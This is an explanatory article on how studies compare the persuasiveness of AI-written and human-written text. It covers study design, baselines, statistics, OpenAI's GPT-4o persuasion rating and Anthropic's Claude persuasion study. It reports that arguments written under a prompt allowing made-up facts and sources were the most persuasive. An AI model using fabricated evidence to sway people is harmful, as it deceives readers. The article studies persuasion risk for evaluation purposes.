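# Average Results and Individual Wins in Studies Comparing AI and Human Persuasion

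## What is compared when AI text is tested against human text?

Researchers test how persuasive AI systems are by comparing how many minds are changed by AI-written text and by human-written text. The AI text can have no advantage on average and still be more persuasive in particular cases.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for one of the company's models, reports a well-known example in which the AI had no advantage over professional writers in aggregate but did better in three of twelve comparisons. The systems tested in such studies are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Political scientists, psychologists, AI companies and government institutes have run persuasion experiments on them since the early 2020s, mostly out of concern that propagandists or political campaigns could use them to produce effective material cheaply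 and in bulk. The human comparison helps researchers interpret the results, because a three-point shift on a hundred-point scale may be alarming or unremarkable depending on how far a human writer can move readers.

### A typical experiment

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, used a fairly simple version of the standard design. Late in 2022 they asked 1,203 Americans how strongly they supported a smoking ban in public places, averaging five questions into a score from 0 to 100. They excluded anyone who scored above 95, since those scores could barely rise. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read a message by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, another read one by an ordinary member of the public, and a third read a GPT-3 message that another participant had picked out of five. The control group read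 something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing. Everyone then answered the same five questions again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the text, so a later gap between them must come from the text or from chance. People's answers shift a little between two askings even when nobody has tried to persuade them, because they misread a question, lose attention, or guess at what the researchers want. The control group accounts for this shift, so the *persuasive effect* of a message is how far it moves readers' agreement compared with the control group. For the smoking ban, the effect was 3.62 points for the AI messages and 3.36 points for the human ones. The *difference* is the AI's effect minus the human's, here +0.26 points, so a positive value favours the AI.

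Readers in these experiments usually do not know who wrote a text, and they rarely guess that it was AI. In a second experiment by Bai and colleagues, on banning assault weapons, 94.4% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. The experiments therefore compare the texts themselves, with little influence from readers' feelings about AI.

Researchers can also skip the opening questions, since random assignment balances the groups. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured agreement only once per topic. Their 8,221 American respondents first gave opinions on four claims they had read nothing about, which supplied the control data, and then read articles on two other topics. Agreement with the claim was 24.4% without an article, 47.4% after real propaganda and 43.5% after GPT-3's version. The persuasive effects were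 therefore 23.0 and 19.1 percentage points, a difference of −3.9. These points measure the share of readers who agree, whereas Bai and colleagues measured steps on a scale of agreement, so the 23.0 here can't be compared directly with their 3.36.

Asking people for their opinions beforehand makes the results more precise, because people start from very different opinions and the analysis can remove much of that variation by accounting for the starting point. However, in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, the AI company Anthropic (2024) cautioned that people in its own before-and-after study may have been reluctant to move far from an answer they had just committed to.

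### Separate comparisons and their average

Bai and colleagues tested two issues, and the AI came out slightly ahead on the smoking ban (+0.26) and slightly behind on assault weapons (−0.52). The table below uses only invented numbers to show how larger gaps in the same pattern produce the full puzzle. The first three columns of figures give average agreement after reading, and each persuasive effect is the text's score minus the control group's.

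| Issue (invented) | Control | AI text | Human text | AI's effect | Human's effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle lanes | 50 | 56 | 53 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| School uniforms | 40 | 42 | 45 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Average | | | | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each issue here is an *instance*, a unit on which researchers compare AI and human separately. In other studies, the instance is an issue argued in one direction, a single text, or one human persuader. The *aggregate result* is the difference averaged over all instances in the study, which is zero here. A *win* is an instance in which the AI beat the human. Going by the raw estimates, the AI won one of the two instances. A reader could therefore correctly report a tie from the bottom row alone or an AI victory from the cycle lanes alone.

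### Which humans?

The *human baseline* is the human text or human persuader that the AI is compared against, and it varies widely between studies. Bai and colleagues used members of the public and offered a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. Anthropic did much the same, and acknowledged that its writers were not experts in persuasion. OpenAI used articles by professionals. Goldstein and colleagues used articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. These were a less demanding standard than they might seem, because the originals contained typos and grammatical errors.

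The same AI can have a larger or smaller lead depending on which humans it is compared with. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed policy by text chat with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI led randomly chosen crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) by 8.2 points, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite competitive debaters, all of whom had at least reached the semi-finals of a major international competition, by 4.6. The lead over debaters was only a little over half the lead over crowd workers, so a model that only just beat crowd workers could easily lose to debaters.

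The human text may also have a different purpose from the AI's. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomised trial, used a 642-word patient page from a medical journal as its human baseline. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to write exactly as many words, which removes length as an explanation for any difference in results. But the page was an educational summary of screening recommendations, while GPT-4.1 was told to persuade, and that difference would partly explain a better result for the AI.

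The AI and human messages can also differ in format. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign advertisement on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points over a placebo group, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. The advertisement was a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison is sensible for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it cannot separate the effect of who made the argument from the effect of having a conversation about it.

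A technical fault in Chen and colleagues' study shows why the human baseline belongs in the same experiment as the AI. On a second issue, the minimum wage, participants saw a blank page instead of the human video, so the researchers had to borrow a human effect of 9.7 percentage points from an earlier experiment. When they reweighted that experiment's participants to resemble the new ones, the figure fell to 5.9. The AI's effect was 13.6 points, so its lead was 3.9 points without reweighting and 7.7 with it, even though the two studies were unusually similar.

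### Changed minds and good impressions

All the figures so far measure *attitude change*, which is how much a text changes what readers think about the issue. Some studies instead ask readers how convincing or effective they find the text, which is called *perceived persuasiveness*. These ratings are easier to collect, but they don't measure whether readers changed their minds.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had people write short paragraphs on political questions and then gave them AI versions to edit and approve. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated those paragraphs 23.4 points more informative than the human ones on a 0–100 scale. Other readers reported their opinions before and after reading paragraphs from the same collection, and the AI-assisted ones moved them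 only 1.41 points further than the human ones. Rating informativeness and changing one's opinion are different tasks, so the ratio of the two numbers means little, but anyone who had seen only the ratings would have expected a far bigger effect on opinion.

People can even rate a conversation as more persuasive when it changes their minds less. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people in the UK talked with a version of GPT-5. Participants rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. This is surely in part because people who already agreed with the model had less room to move towards its position.

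Ratings have some value. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. But a correlation across readers does not establish which of two texts works better. If some readers gave every text a high rating and agreed with every claim, while others gave every text a low rating and rejected every claim, ratings and attitudes would correlate strongly even if the ratings carried no information about the texts.

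Some assessments of AI persuasion rely largely on how persuasive people think a text is, rather than on whether it changes their attitudes. According to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk mainly because of raters' perceptions, with little experimental evidence of changed attitudes. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined twelve comparisons of AI and human persuasion from seven studies. For two of the twelve, they used perceived effectiveness because no measure closer to belief change was available.

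### How sure can anyone be of a difference?

If Bai and colleagues had repeated the smoking-ban experiment with new participants, they would have got a different result from +0.26, because each group would have contained different people. The difference might have been +1.1 or −0.7. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation between repetitions. In their experiment it was about 0.95 points, several times larger than the difference itself. A larger sample reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many readers.

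A *95% confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range, reaching roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. For the smoking ban it runs from −1.60 to +2.12. If researchers ran the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. (Charts need a careful look here. The error bars in Anthropic's 2024 results extend only one standard error each way, and bars of that length miss the true value about a third of the time.)

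The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true difference were exactly zero. For the smoking ban the p-value was .787, so a gap at least that large would appear in nearly four out of five repetitions even if the AI and the humans were equally persuasive. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below .05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that there is no difference.

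At the .05 threshold, one test in twenty will come out significant even when there is no real difference. Such a result is called a *false positive*, and the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of tests. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how individual human persuaders compared with the AI. If every persuader had been as good as the AI, about 16 of them (5% of 318) would have looked significantly better by luck. Only three did, but a reader who didn't know to expect 16 might have concluded that those three people were more persuasive than the AI.

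The opposite mistake, which is at least as common, is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". A nonsignificant result means that the data are compatible with zero difference, but they are usually compatible with a range of other differences too. The smoking-ban interval runs from an AI that is 1.60 points less persuasive than the human writers to one that is 2.12 points more persuasive, and the human writers' whole effect was 3.36 points. Bai and colleagues did report some positive evidence of a tie, a Bayes factor of about 25, which means that their data were about 25 times as probable under a zero difference as under the alternative they tested. How much weight that deserves depends on how large a difference the alternative allowed for.

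In Anthropic's 2024 test of its model Claude 3 Opus, the human-written arguments scored highest, but the test did not show that the gap was more than chance. Anthropic described the model as "roughly as persuasive as humans". To show that two sources are equally persuasive, researchers have to say beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

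A narrow interval around zero tells us only about the average difference. Hölbling and colleagues estimated the overall difference between AI and human persuasion at 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so a large average advantage for either side is unlikely across those studies. They added that this does not rule out meaningful differences in particular settings. The invented table above shows how this can happen, since the differences in its two rows are not zero but average to exactly zero.

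## What did OpenAI report when it tested GPT-4o against professional writers?

In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, the average and a set of individual results seem to disagree. The company launched the model in May 2024 and published its system card on 8 August. At the time, OpenAI was tracking four kinds of severe risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated GPT-4o "medium" on persuasion and "low" on the rest. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o medium risk overall.

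For the text part of the test, OpenAI used GPT-4o to write articles and run chatbots on a few political topics. It measured how much these changed participants' opinions and compared them with articles by professional human writers. OpenAI reported that the AI interventions (articles and chats) were "not more persuasive than human-written content in aggregate", but "exceeded the human interventions in three instances out of twelve".

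OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's text "marginally" crossed from low into medium risk, based on preregistered thresholds (ones written down before seeing the data). Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel from across the company that reviews such results, recommended a rating of "borderline medium".

### What were the twelve instances?

OpenAI did not list the twelve instances in its written account, but the labels on its chart suggest what they were. The chart has six bars each for abortion, the minimum wage, immigration and an aggregate of the three. In each group, three bars are labeled "liberal" and three "conservative". Each set of three probably represents the professional article, the GPT-4o article and the GPT-4o chatbot, all arguing in the same political direction. Each set would then contain two comparisons of AI with human, which makes twelve across the three topics and two directions.

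Another chart in the same document supports this reading. It covers OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4o helped people answer questions about creating biological threats. Participants had help from the internet, GPT-4o or a special research version of GPT-4o. For each stage of the process, the labels "expert" and "novice" appear three times each, once for each kind of help. However, those labels describe the participants, so "liberal" and "conservative" might also describe the readers' politics rather than the direction of the argument. There would still be twelve instances, but a win would mean that GPT-4o did better with, for example, conservative readers on immigration. Either reading is an inference, and the rest of this account assumes that the labels refer to the direction of the argument.

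If the reconstruction is right, the twelve instances are not fully independent, because OpenAI used each of only six human results twice, once against the GPT-4o article and once against the chatbot. If, for example, the professional article for the liberal side on immigration was weak, or its readers were unusually stubborn, both AI formats would probably beat it, and one bad human result would produce two AI wins. The three wins could therefore come from as few as two human results.

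Half of the instances would also compare a chatbot with an article, a difference in format like the one between Chen and colleagues' chatbots and video advertisement. In its written account, OpenAI does not say which three instances the AI won, or whether it won them as a chatbot. When Hackenburg and colleagues later had both the AI and the humans chat, ChatGPT-4o was among the models that were more persuasive than their expert humans.

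"In aggregate" may refer to more than one number. The aggregate part of the chart has the same six bars as each topic, so OpenAI seems to have averaged over topics separately for the liberal and conservative sides. Each side had two AI formats, so there would be four average comparisons. The AI was presumably not ahead in any of them, but OpenAI did not describe how it reached the overall verdict.

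### What did OpenAI leave out?

Most importantly, OpenAI did not report what rule it used to decide that the AI had "exceeded" the human articles. It may have counted every instance in which the AI's raw estimate was higher, only those in which the lead was statistically significant, or only those in which the lead passed some minimum size.

Whether three wins out of twelve is a good result for GPT-4o depends on how a win is defined. If a win only requires a higher raw estimate, three would be a rather poor result, because two equally persuasive sides would each lead in about half of the instances. If a win requires a statistically significant lead, three would be a good result, because such leads are rare between equally persuasive sides, and GPT-4o could also have smaller leads in several of the other nine instances.

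The written account also has no confidence intervals for the text test. The AI may have been level with the professionals, well behind them, or slightly ahead if OpenAI counted only statistically significant differences.

Readers could judge how likely this is from the sample size, but OpenAI gave one only for its voice test. The reconstructed design needs eighteen groups of participants (three topics, two directions, and three kinds of material), plus control groups, unless the same people took part on several topics. In the smoking-ban experiment by Bai and colleagues, groups of about 300 people gave a standard error of roughly 0.95 points for the difference between AI and human messages. If OpenAI had 100 people in each group (an invented number) and their answers varied as much, the standard error for one instance would be about 1.6 points. The 95% interval would then extend 3.2 points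 either side of the estimate, nearly as much as the effect of the human messages in the smoking-ban experiment.

OpenAI also did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether a result crossed them. Preregistering them was still good practice, because it stops a company from changing them once it knows the result.

OpenAI also did not say who the professional writers were, how many articles they wrote, or whether they wrote them for the test. It said that across its risk evaluations it tried various methods to bring out a model's full abilities, "including custom training where relevant", but not whether it had trained a version of GPT-4o to be persuasive. Such a version might have done better than the one people could use.

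### The four levels of persuasion risk

The ratings come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out how the company would test for severe risks and respond to them. It defined four levels of persuasion risk by comparing AI content with increasingly powerful kinds of human persuasion.

| Level | How persuasive the AI's content is | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
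| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Such articles are already very common and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human-written content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or to a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Using the model would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
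| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It could be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent is. It presumably meant someone who can change the opinion of a whole nation, such as an exceptional political leader. An experiment with articles and survey questions probably could not test for that, and OpenAI acknowledged that its levels and thresholds were "speculative".

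The levels make more sense given the company's concern about cost. Good persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model can produce anything within its ability for almost nothing. An AI that is only as good as a human writer is therefore still useful to a propagandist or a scammer, who can get thousands of competent articles for the price of one.

A Medium rating requires only that the AI's writing be *comparable* to typical human writing. A tie on average could justify that rating even if the AI had won none of the twelve instances.

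The rating had little practical effect because the 2023 framework let OpenAI release any model that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. GPT-4o would have qualified whether it was rated low or medium. If it had been rated high before safeguards, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk to medium before releasing it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025.

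### What part did the three wins play in the rating?

If "not more persuasive" means a tie, GPT-4o's text was roughly as persuasive as professional articles on average, which is enough for a Medium rating under the definition, even without the three wins. OpenAI would then have included the wins for completeness. The later Medium rating for o1 fits this reading, because OpenAI described o1's arguments as about as persuasive as human-written text on the same topics and did not claim that o1 beat the best human writers.

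The word "marginally" is harder to explain on this reading. OpenAI's own example of typical human writing was an op-ed from a reputable news source, which is professional work or close to it. A model that tied with professional writers would seem to fall well within Medium. Perhaps GPT-4o was somewhat behind the professionals on average, and OpenAI thought it was close enough. Or perhaps the preregistered thresholds were stricter than the definition.

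The framework itself contains some sign of a stricter standard. It includes a mock scorecard, with placeholders such as "X%" for numbers, to illustrate how OpenAI might present its results. The mock model has a Medium rating for persuasion before safeguards, and part of the evidence is that its political articles change people's beliefs *significantly more* than human-written ones do. If OpenAI had applied that standard to GPT-4o, the average result would not have met it, and only the three wins could have supported a Medium rating. But OpenAI warned that all the scorecard's details were purely illustrative, and the mock model gets its rating despite doing no better than humans at raising donations.

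In its framework, OpenAI also promised to test for the "worst case", meaning a version of the model with specially written prompts and extra training for a particular kind of misuse. OpenAI did not say that a model's risk level should depend on its results on the topics where it does best.

OpenAI has not published enough to show whether the three wins decided the medium-risk rating, tipped a close judgement, or played no part. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026), an article about how companies turn test results into public claims about risk, uses the persuasion result as its main case. Samadi is concerned that OpenAI gathered mixed findings under one medium-risk label. The findings also varied by format, with GPT-4o's voice doing worse than its text.

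### The voice test

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice separately, with a different method. It recruited more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe for one party, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Some participants listened to an audio clip by GPT-4o or a human, and others had a conversation with one or the other. OpenAI then measured the effect on what it called "hypothetical party preferences" and surveyed participants again a week later.

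The AI clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and the AI conversations were 65% as effective as the human conversations. OpenAI's chart gives the underlying effect sizes without written labels for each group, but readers can match them using the two ratios.

| Format | AI's effect | Human's effect | AI's effect as share of human's | AI's effect after a week | Human's effect after a week |
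|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% | 0.82% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% | −0.72% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o was behind humans by 3.11 points in conversation and by 1.74 points in the clips. Humans were more persuasive in conversation than in clips, but GPT-4o was not. A week later, most of the effect had disappeared for both humans and GPT-4o. OpenAI played participants clips arguing the opposite case only after they had completed the second survey, so those clips can't explain the drop.

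The human and AI formats match in the conversation test, unlike in the text test. The human side also resembles one of OpenAI's own examples for Medium, a conversation with a randomly chosen person.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice Low, so it evidently did not count 65% or 78% of the human effect as comparable. This gives a rough idea of the company's threshold, but it is of limited use for interpreting the text result, because the two tests measured different opinions and OpenAI may have set a different threshold for each.

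OpenAI reported the voice results only as averages, without breaking them down by message, speaker or political direction, so it had no individual wins to report. If it had split the results into twelve smaller comparisons, GPT-4o's voice might well have come out ahead in one or two, even with the same average. The text result looks more mixed than the voice result partly because OpenAI broke it down in more detail.

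### "About a quarter of the time"

Some journalists reported the three wins more loosely than OpenAI had. The day after publication, The AI Report, an AI news outlet, wrote that "in 3 out of 12 cases" GPT-4o had produced text that was better at swaying opinions than human text. It quoted OpenAI's full statement underneath but credited the finding to red-teamers, the outside testers OpenAI brings in to look for weaknesses. OpenAI had described the persuasion test as a separate exercise with survey participants. The Verge's story, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*, was more careful, explaining that some samples of the model's writing could be more persuasive than human text but that the model was not more persuasive overall.

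OpenAI compared the average responses of two groups of readers in each of twelve combinations of topic, direction and format, and the AI was more convincing in three. Other press coverage said that the AI was more convincing "about a quarter of the time". That wording suggests that people who read both AI and human articles would find the AI's more convincing one time in four, which OpenAI did not measure.

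Suppose, hypothetically, that the AI leads by 3 points in three instances and trails by 1 point in the other nine. It wins a quarter of the instances, but the aggregate result is a tie because the average difference is (3 × 3 − 9 × 1) / 12 = 0. Suppose also that the opinion shifts of people who read the same text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If we randomly pick an instance, then one reader of its AI text and one reader of its human text, the difference between their shifts has a standard deviation of about 21 points, much larger than a 3-point lead. The AI's reader moves further towards the argument about 56% of the time in the three instances the AI wins and about 48% of the time in the nine it loses. Across all twelve instances, the AI's reader moves further half the time, although the AI wins only a quarter of the instances.

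OpenAI did not report how many times the human articles beat the AI, though the phrase also suggests that the professionals were more convincing in the remaining three-quarters of instances. If OpenAI counted only statistically significant differences as wins, most of the other nine instances might have had no winner.

Finally, GPT-4o's wins in a quarter of these twelve instances don't show that it would win a quarter of political arguments in general. OpenAI chose the topics, and it tested only three familiar, divisive American issues, on which many people have already made up their minds. GPT-4o might have won far more often, or not at all, on tax policy or local planning.

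## How do studies turn many readers and texts into one overall result?

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic explained how it had averaged its results when it compared five of its Claude models with human writers in April 2024.

Anthropic chose 28 topics on which it expected few people to have settled views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. It wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each topic, 56 in total. Three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words for every claim. Anthropic also prompted each model to write four arguments per claim: one to convince sceptics, one in the role of an expert persuasive writer, one using logical reasoning, and one in which it could make up facts, statistics and sources.

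The table uses invented numbers to show how ratings for one claim are averaged. Three readers rated their support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument.

| Argument (invented) | Shifts of the three readers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI, case for sceptics | 0, 0, +1 | 0.33 |
| AI, expert writer | 0, +1, 0 | 0.33 |
| AI, logical reasoning | +1, 0, +1 | 0.67 |
| AI, fabrication allowed | +1, +2, 0 | 1.00 |
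| **AI average** | | **0.58** |
| Human writer A | 0, 0, +1 | 0.33 |
| Human writer B | +1, +1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Human writer C | +2, 0, +1 | 1.00 |
| **Human average** | | **0.67** |

Anthropic averaged in this way over all 56 claims. By design, the human score is based on 504 ratings of 168 arguments, and each model's score on 672 ratings of 224 arguments. Together, the human and model scores use 3,864 ratings. The public dataset has 3,939, according to *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), and the other 75 presumably come from Anthropic's control condition.

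In that condition, people read AI arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions hardly moved. This suggests that careless answering did not produce the shifts. It is weaker evidence that readers weren't just trying to please the researchers, because few people would feel obliged to change their answers about facts like these. But a wish to please would raise the AI and human scores alike and leave the difference between them much the same.

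Anthropic then ran a t-test on each pair of sources. A t-test divides the gap between two averages by its standard error, and a large ratio is unlikely to arise by chance. Five models and the humans make fifteen pairs, so Anthropic also applied a false discovery rate correction, which adjusts for running many tests at once. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant in these tests.

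Three readers per argument can be enough to estimate an average over hundreds of arguments, but they reveal very little about any single argument. Anthropic published two arguments for regulating emotional AI companions, one by Claude 3 Opus and one by a human, and noted that readers had found them equally persuasive. If one of the six readers had changed their rating by one more point, the two scores would have differed by a third of a point, a large gap in a study where most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all.

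### What the average over prompts leaves out

In the invented table, the AI trails the humans by 0.08 points on average, but the argument it wrote when allowed to fabricate beats the human average by 0.33. Anthropic also found that the prompt allowing fabrication was the most persuasive overall, though the effect of prompts varied between models. Arguments from that prompt make up only a quarter of each model's score.

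"Roughly as persuasive as humans" therefore describes an equal mix of four prompts, which nobody is likely to use in practice. A propagandist willing to lie could use the most effective prompt every time, so that prompt's score is probably more relevant to the risk of misuse than the average.

It would still be unfair to set the AI's best prompt against the average human. The human score also mixes strong and weak writers, and the best of them would beat their own average too. The highest of several noisy scores is also partly luck, so researchers who pick the winning prompt after seeing the results will tend to overstate how good it is. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt in a pilot study and testing it again on new readers. (Anthropic put no limits on the human writers' approach, so they could have made things up as well, but it didn't invite them to.)

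### Texts and issues are samples too

Suppose a thousand people read one AI article on abortion, another thousand read one human article, and the AI's readers move two points further. Another two thousand readers would probably give much the same result. But if the researchers tested new articles from the model and another professional, the AI's lead might disappear. With one article per side, a win for AI on abortion means only that this AI article beat this human one. If OpenAI used a single professional article for each topic and direction, the same limit applies to its three wins.

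Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Herbert Clark described it in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), a critique of experiments that tested a sample of people on a sample of words or sentences. Researchers drew conclusions about language in general, but their statistics accounted only for chance in the selection of people. In a summary on a Stanford University web page, Clark calls the resulting statistical claims "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

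Jackson and Jacobs (1983), in *Generalizing about Messages*, applied similar reasoning to research on persuasion and other communication. They wanted researchers to use several messages for each treatment and to count the variation between messages as a source of random error, as Brashers and Jackson (1999) recount in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*. Others proposed that researchers keep running studies with one message each and pool the results later in a meta-analysis. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) defended using several messages within a study as more dependable and more efficient. Pooling works if there are enough studies, but Hölbling and colleagues found only seven that compared AI and human persuasion.

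In social psychology, Judd, Westfall and Kenny revived the argument with *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). A *random factor* is a sample from a larger set, such as a few hundred readers chosen to represent the public. A *fixed factor* is something the researchers care about for its own sake, such as whether the writer was an AI or a human. Texts are nearly always a random factor in persuasion studies, since hardly anyone cares about one particular 250-word argument. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) recommends repeating a study with new materials as well as new participants, because otherwise the repeat can reproduce a quirk of the original materials.

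A study can treat the issues it tests as the only ones of interest or as a sample from a larger set. A regulator worried about a referendum on one question needs a result only for that question, but a company that wants to say how persuasive its model is in general has to treat its issues as a sample.

### How precise can the overall result be?

Suppose a study covers K issues. For each issue, it uses m AI texts and m human texts, and divides n readers among each source's texts. Three kinds of luck affect the overall difference.

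- The true difference varies from issue to issue, with a standard deviation of τ. This is the heterogeneity.
- Texts by the same source on the same issue vary in how persuasive they are, with a standard deviation of ω.
- Readers of the same text respond differently, with a standard deviation of σ.

Averaging over more independent draws reduces each kind of luck, so the variance of the overall difference (the square of its standard error) is approximately

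τ²/K + 2ω²/(mK) + 2σ²/(nK)

The text and reader terms have 2s because the AI and the humans each have their own texts and readers, which add separate random variation. The issue term has no 2 because both sides argue the same issues. If people are easy to persuade about cycle lanes, both sides benefit and the advantage cancels out of the difference, leaving only the extent to which the issue favours the AI or the humans. The control group also cancels out if both sides share it.

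The number of readers, n, appears only in the last term. In an invented case with 12 issues, one text per side, τ = 2 and ω = 1.5, the first two terms are 4/12 + 4.5/12 = 0.71, which has a square root of 0.84. The standard error therefore cannot fall below 0.84 points, however many readers the researchers add. The 95% interval extends at least 1.6 points either side of the estimate, so the study would usually fail to detect a true average lead of one point.

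The next table adds readers with σ = 12, roughly the spread implied by the standard error in Bai and colleagues' smoking-ban experiment. The other values are the invented ones above.

| Issues | Texts per side on each issue | Readers per issue and source | Total readers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 100 | 2,400 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 1 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 1 | 10,000 | 240,000 | 0.84 |
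| 12 | 5 | 100 | 2,400 | 0.81 |
| 48 | 1 | 25 | 2,400 | 0.65 |

Spreading 2,400 readers over 48 issues gives a more precise overall result than putting 240,000 readers on 12. But we can learn almost nothing about any single issue from 25 readers per side, so a design that is good for measuring the overall result can be bad for finding individual wins.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, make the same point about statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. When a study uses a small, fixed set of stimuli, power can level off far below 100%, no matter how many participants are added. Many researchers assume that enough participants will bring it close to 100%. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

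A researcher who treats texts and issues as fixed keeps only the last term of the formula. In the invented case, with 1,000 readers per issue and source, the standard error would then appear to be 0.15 instead of 0.86. If AI and humans were equally persuasive on average across all the issues and texts that could have been used, this mistake would still produce a "significant" lead for one side or the other in about 72% of studies, instead of the intended 5%. With 100 readers per issue and source, the figure would be about 32%, so adding readers makes false positives more common.

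These rates are plausible. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) simulated experiments with language materials and found that tests allowing for only one kind of sampling could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) estimate ω in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*. They had 24 models write three messages each on ten American policy issues and tested the 720 messages on about 26,000 people. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points on average, but the effects of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.42. The standard deviation between models, after adjusting for their size, was only 0.98. Which message people read therefore mattered more than which of two similarly sized models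 had written it.

Replacing 1.5 with 3.42 would raise the minimum standard error in the invented case from 0.84 to about 1.5 points. That is probably too pessimistic for a test of leading models, because some of the 24 models were tiny and wrote incoherent messages, which may have widened the spread. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's persuasive effect varied between issues, with a standard deviation of 2.32. This isn't an estimate of τ, because it leaves out the human effect, which may have risen and fallen with the AI's.

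The human baseline was ten messages, one per issue. If human messages vary as much as the AI ones did, the choice of those ten alone adds a standard error of about 1.1 points (3.42/√10) to the human average. The messages also weren't a random sample, since an earlier study had already found them persuasive. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than these messages, but with only ten messages, that result is weak evidence about human writers in general.

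In their main study of how readers perceive AI-assisted writing, Röttger and colleagues collected 10,008 paragraphs from 1,501 writers on 100 political propositions, so one unusually good or bad paragraph could hardly affect the average.

### Mixed-effects models

Researchers rarely work through the formula by hand. They usually fit a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates the average difference together with the random variation around it. For a study of AI and human texts, a full version treats each reader's final opinion as a sum of several parts:

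opinion = average for human texts + issue + (average difference + issue's own deviation from it, if the text is by AI) + text + reader

The average difference is a fixed effect, a single number the researchers want to estimate. The deviations for issues, texts and readers are random effects. The model assumes that each kind of deviation follows a bell curve and estimates the widths of the curves, τ, ω and σ. It also accounts for which readers shared a text, so a thousand readers of one article don't count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the writer.

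The result depends on which random effects the researchers include. In the 2026 study of AI against expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues modelled each person's opinion after the conversation using their opinion beforehand, the issue, the type of persuader and the number of earlier conversations they had taken part in. They added random effects for the individual persuader and the individual being persuaded, so twenty conversations with one brilliant debater would not count as twenty separate pieces of evidence about debaters.

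The main model treated the ten issues as fixed and did not let the AI's lead vary between them. The lead of 4.6 points over elite debaters, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1, is therefore an average for those ten issues. If the standard deviation of the lead across issues (τ) were 2 points, an invented value, treating the issues as a sample would widen the interval to roughly 2.7 to 6.5, and the AI would still be clearly ahead. Treating the issues as fixed is also reasonable here because they were not a random sample of political issues. The debaters had voted for the ones they expected to argue best.

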